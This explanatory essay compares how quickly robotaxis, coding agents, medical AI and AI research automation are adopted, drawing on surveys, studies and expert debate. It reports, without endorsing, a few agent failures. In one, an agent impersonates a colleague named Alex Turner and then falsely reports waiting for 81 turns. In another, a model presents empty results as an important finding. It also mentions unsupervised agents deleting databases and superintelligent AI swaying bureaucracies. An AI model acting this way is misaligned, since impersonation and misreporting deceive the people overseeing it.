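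A car can't drive into a construction zone five times and keep the best attempt. It can check its plans, and Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard system that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, but that check has to happen in real time, before the car moves. This limit applies only partly to an AI doctor, which can redo a diagnosis many times before anyone acts on it but can't undo an operation.

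Retrying helps less if an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. If only half of the retries in the example succeed, the chance of completing all 100 steps falls to about 58 per cent. The agent also has to notice an error before it can retry. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model review the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 per cent of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe another released run, in which an agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

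Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their results don't show how often agents catch their errors and go on to succeed. They do show that retrying has limits even in software. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the other 60, the fault usually lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again. A reset also doesn't undo effects on the outside world, so an agent that restarts from a saved state may make the same payment twice.

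Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested in 2025 that models were still worse than humans at noticing and correcting their own errors and at learning without large amounts of easily collected data. Once they reached human level at both, she told Narayanan, developers might not need massive data collection to add nines of reliability. Narayanan thought a long grind was more likely but agreed that it wasn't logically necessary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tends to support his view, arguing that more capable models do not automatically become more reliable. Karpathy's experience tends to support Cotra's, because the models gained the coherence and tenacity over long tasks that he credited in far less time than his team at Tesla needed for its nines. For coding, Cotra's view looks more plausible now than it did in 2025.

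### Human review speeds adoption, then slows it

A programmer can read an agent's code before releasing it, whereas a robotaxi passenger can't approve every turn. Human review is the main reason people can use unreliable software years before they could use an equally unreliable car, but it also limits how much of that software they can use.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe programming as a sandwich: engineers decide what to build, write it, then test it and take responsibility for it. Agents have greatly shrunk the middle layer, but people still do most of the work in the outer two, which limits how much faster software is released. One study they cite found eight times as much code but only 30 per cent more releases. Willison told his readers that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. Lee recommended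 the essay as "a much-needed corrective" to fears of mass layoffs, so by June 2026 he was endorsing a case for slow change that does not involve depots or roads.

Companies could stop reviewing what AI agents do. Narayanan and Kapoor think stories of unsupervised agents deleting databases make the news because they are rare, and they want law and professional norms to keep people accountable. The AI Futures Project would expect the least careful firms to lead others to do the same. Second Thoughts suggests this might happen through competition, since a startup that ignores the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete firms that follow them.

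Which of them is right probably depends, again, on how much damage errors do. A firm that drops review will undercut its rivals if its mistakes are minor, but it may fail as Cruise did if they are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody has good data on how often people already use AI unsupervised in high-stakes work.

### Teenagers and AlphaZero

Self-driving software improves in a loop. Better cars can drive in more places, where they collect better data, which engineers use to improve the cars. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself, improved in a similar loop and surpassed every human chess player within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could scale up each round. They expect the same of other consequential work that is hard to simulate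 and where errors do serious harm.

The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive with very little practice and almost no crashes. If people can learn from so little data, future AI might too, and the loop would then need far fewer rounds. This is a good argument against any fixed limit on how fast AI can spread, but a weaker one about timing, because teenagers have sixteen years' experience of seeing and moving before their first lesson, and nobody knows when AI will learn as efficiently. Fast learning also doesn't settle whether people will trust the result. A teenager gets a licence after a short test, but Waymo needs hundreds of millions of miles to show statistically that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, however quickly the cars learned to drive.

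Coding agents learn more like AlphaZero than like Waymo, because they can run a program, see whether it passes its tests and try again at no risk to anybody. Chatbots get feedback from an enormous number of conversations, although users may be satisfied with wrong answers. An AI doctor may wait months to find out whether a treatment worked, and it can't experiment freely on patients. Narayanan adds that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. Much of what it needs to know there is a trade secret or something employees have never written down.

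Cotra countered that skills learned in simulated tasks might transfer to real work. After ten million practice runs on video games and similar tasks, a model might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill that a company had developed almost entirely in the lab, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

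### The last job and the first lab

Cotra thought that she and Narayanan were partly answering different questions. He was asking when AI would have spread everywhere, which depends on the most conservative hospitals and law firms. She was asking where explosive consequences would appear first. She compared this to the difference in logic between a statement about every case and a statement that at least one case exists. AI can have enormous effects somewhere in a country decades before the last job there is automated. Waymo's expansion is evidence about Narayanan's question.

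Cotra and the AI Futures Project think that place is probably an AI company. Staff there need no permit to use a new model, they are unusually skilled with it, and a failed experiment wastes computing time but doesn't hurt a passenger. If AI speeds up AI research enough, each model helps build a better one. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to overcome the remaining obstacles outside AI companies, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is the most speculative part of its case, and the group supports it with little more than signs that officials already use chatbots.

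Narayanan and Kapoor deny that self-improvement would have this effect, because many of the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. For example, improving a model doesn't shorten a drug trial or change liability law. But they admit in a footnote to their AI as Normal Technology guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly improves its own capabilities.

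Slow adoption elsewhere might make the change feel more abrupt. Cotra worried that companies would put most of their effort into research and little into consumer products, leaving the public few warning signs before a very capable system arrived. She asked Narayanan what he would think if he looked inside the companies and saw AI leading teams, making procurement decisions and moving large sums of money. He said it would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

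## How quickly have language models and coding agents spread?

In August 2024, 21 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed a national sample of working-age Americans. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they reported that 39.4 per cent used generative AI and 10.6 per cent had used it every day of the previous week. They also estimated that AI assisted 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all work hours. These results can support a case for either fast or slow adoption, depending on whether one counts users or hours. Neither figure measures AI's effect on output or employment.

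### Many users, few hours

The economists have repeated the survey every quarter. Their current series gives 44.6 per cent of adults for the summer of 2024, not the 39.4 per cent they first published, so anyone who compares the old headline with the newest wave will overstate the growth. The table uses only the current series. Its first row comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, its second from the companion series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the rest from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

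| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% | 38% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 36% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | 39% |
| Work hours with AI assistance | 4.1% | 6.3% | 54% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 38% |

Reaching 62 per cent of adults within four years of ChatGPT's release is very fast, but the share of work hours with AI assistance is growing more slowly than Waymo has recently grown in California. At the rate in the table, that share doubles in a little under three years. But AI already assists about one work hour in 16, and Waymo would need more than nine doublings to reach the same share of American trips.

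AI saves little time, about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week when averaged over everyone with a job. Workers saved time equal to roughly 39 per cent of their AI-assisted hours in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2026, even though coding agents started to work properly in between. These figures are workers' own guesses, which may not count the hours an agent spends on a task while the worker does something else. Late adopters may also have jobs that suit AI less well. Still, this is some of the better evidence that AI can become more capable without bringing more benefit, even when it needs no new equipment.

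In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". Their St. Louis Fed column of the same title draws on data from nearly 14,000 workers. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 per cent of job tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them. Common forecasts of which jobs AI suits predicted that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use it, but 16.8 per cent do. The use of AI for prescribing treatments is also below forecast. The economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors, which may be slowing adoption. By contrast, 49 per cent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted rate, perhaps because no one prevents them from using it.

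People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. Among people who do similar work, age, education and sex explain little of the difference in how much they use it. If adoption depends on learning, the share of tasks people use AI for should keep growing for years even if the models stop improving.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports Census Bureau data in which about 18 per cent of American firms used AI at the end of 2025. Another survey in the same note gives 78 per cent when it weights firms by number of employees. The 18 per cent figure mostly reflects small businesses. As TechInformed explains, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 per cent of all firms but have 56 per cent of the employees, and large firms adopt AI earlier.

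Firms seem to be catching up with their staff. The Census rate rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, while the share of workers who use AI at work rose by about 12 per cent. That fits the AI Futures Project's description of doctors who consult ChatGPT while their hospital is still holding meetings about AI.

### Programmers took about a year

Coding should show how fast AI can spread when it faces few obstacles. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025. By June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were describing supervising agents as the norm for software engineers. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* that AI wrote half of Google's new production code in autumn 2025 and 75 per cent by April 2026, with engineers approving it. Waymo has spread far more slowly. Lee's fourth premise, that expansion proceeds place by place, is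 wrong for coding agents.

The share of code that AI writes says much less about how much work it has taken over. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding, depending on the study. A standard formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows why this matters. If writing code takes a fraction f of the total time and an agent makes it k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

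1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Releases rose 30 per cent while the amount of code rose eightfold. If agents made writing code eight times faster, this implies that writing code had taken up about 26 per cent of the work, well within the range from the older studies. An agent that wrote code instantly would then raise the gain only from 30 to about 36 per cent. This calculation is rough, because agents may write eight lines where a person would have written three, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that perfect code-writing alone would change little from here.

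The weak point in this argument is that f can rise. If agents also take over testing, planning and maintenance, the formula applies to a much larger part of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will always have harder decisions left to make and that someone must be accountable for the result. The accountability point is persuasive for a bank but less so for a start-up with little to lose, and even for a bank it doesn't establish how many accountable people are needed.

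SWE-chat, a dataset of real coding sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor also cite, gives some idea of what programmers still do. Only 44 per cent of the code that agents produced remained in the versions developers saved. Developers more often asked the agent to explain existing code (19 per cent of requests) than to write new code (13 per cent). When they accepted the agent's code without supervising it, that code introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The developers volunteered their logs, so they may not be typical.

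### Inside the AI companies

Cotra and the AI Futures Project expect AI to have large early effects inside AI companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, concludes that AI was automating some components of AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Agents handled roughly one change in eight alone, although AI writes most of the company's code.

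The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer on November 29 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This is hard to reconcile with the October finding unless he was using the phrase loosely. AI can help with nearly every step of building a model without making the whole process much faster, for instance if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power. More frequent releases don't prove that capabilities are improving faster either. The October conclusion deserves more weight than an interview remark because it came from a formal risk assessment, though much could have changed if the November gains came from newer models.

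Anthropic seems to be further along. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company from the inside and estimated that its models' capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

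OpenAI's results fall between these. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents finished without help 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed three quarters of complex programming tasks on the software that runs its models. The company said humans were still central to AI development. Some of its researchers were nonetheless running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, so they evidently find them useful.

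Inventing new methods still looks difficult for models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covers only one, ambitious technique, so a model could fail it and still save its developers a great deal of work.

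These reports show that agents spread through AI companies within about a year and that people still have plenty of work to do. It is still unclear whether agents have sped up progress, with estimates ranging from no significant effect to a doubling.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The staff graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average in October 2026. They count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work had a person submitted it.

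GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, ran an experiment on other models and set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as an important finding about what those models could do. A supervisor who read only the conclusion might miss this mistake, though one who knew the subject would probably notice it.

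Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the next round met the standard for employees on any task. However, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent, up from its predecessor's 65 per cent three weeks earlier. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work at analysing a data centre.

This is close to Lee's argument about safety drivers. If a model does 82 per cent of what the job requires, somebody still has to find the other 18 per cent. Unlike a robotaxi company, Epoch doesn't have to wait for a model that can do everything. Its staff dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and they now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to pass the same threshold one by one. An office can adopt AI this way long before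 any employee becomes unnecessary.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Medical AI is the clearest case of software that needs many of the same permissions as a self-driving car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for governments, puts the extra time before wide clinical use at three to five years. That is close to Waymo's diffusion lag, even though medical software doesn't require vehicles or depots.

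Some regulators are moving sooner. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Nolla says this is a first in the United States. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, which is easier because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

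For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample. At first, the physician's job is much like that of a safety driver, who can step in before any harm occurs. Later review can still limit the harm from a wrong cream, because the patient can stop using it, but it could not prevent a car crash.

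A sample of 100 or 500 patients is tiny by Waymo's standards. By the same statistical rule that required 273 million miles without a fatal crash, 100 patients without a serious error would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below 3 per cent, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6 per cent. If one patient in 2,000 had a dangerous condition that the AI mistook for acne, there would be about a 78 per cent chance that the first 500 included no such patient. Physicians would therefore stop checking every case before they had good evidence about how the AI handles rare ones.

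That may be a reasonable risk for acne cream but not for chemotherapy. Utah has kept the harm from errors low by limiting what the AI may prescribe, much as Waymo began in quiet Phoenix suburbs. If other states copy the approach, medical AI may spread condition by condition, with a new approval for each. That would still be slow, but a company could add a condition across a whole state on the day it got permission.

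### The missing white-collar jobs

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, employment figures should eventually show it. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired and treats AI as only a possible cause.

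AI could account for a gap of that size. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so the 2.2 per cent of hours that workers say they save equals the work of about 3.5 million people. The timing fits less well, because white-collar employment began to fall five months after ChatGPT's release, and more than a year later AI was saving just 1.6 per cent of work hours. Interest rates had also risen steeply since March 2022, which would discourage hiring with or without AI. And a trend from before the pandemic may be a poor guide to how many office workers companies would want after it.

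Layoffs provide little evidence that AI has had a large effect on jobs. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. Narayanan and Kapoor found that only Nespresso had done so by late May 2026, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers in the state. Companies have reasons not to tick the box, but in a separate survey of more than 1,000 executives, only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use, while 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI.

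Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that layoffs are the wrong measure of AI's effect on jobs, because companies can shrink more cheaply by hiring fewer people. Their evidence on hiring is less reassuring than their title. They cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that American software employment is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9 per cent fewer jobs than without AI. The estimate leaves out self-employed programmers, so the true loss may be smaller.

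Workers are already delegating tasks to AI. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, based on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, cautions that AI can take over particular tasks without displacing people from their jobs. So far the labour market looks more like that than like the mass replacement some forecasters expect. An effect on employment is easiest to see in software.

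| | Robotaxis | Coding agents | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first product to wide use | Over six years since the first public driverless service, and still about one US trip in 10,000 | About 16 months among software engineers | Not yet in wide use for independent treatment; three to five extra years expected |
| Cost of error | High, including deaths | Low for a prototype, high for a bank | Low for acne cream, high for most serious illness |
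| Permits | Vary by state | Few | State approval for a narrow list of treatments |
| Remaining human role | Remote help, cleaning and repair | Deciding what to build, checking it and answering for it | Approving early prescriptions, then checking samples; nearly all other care |
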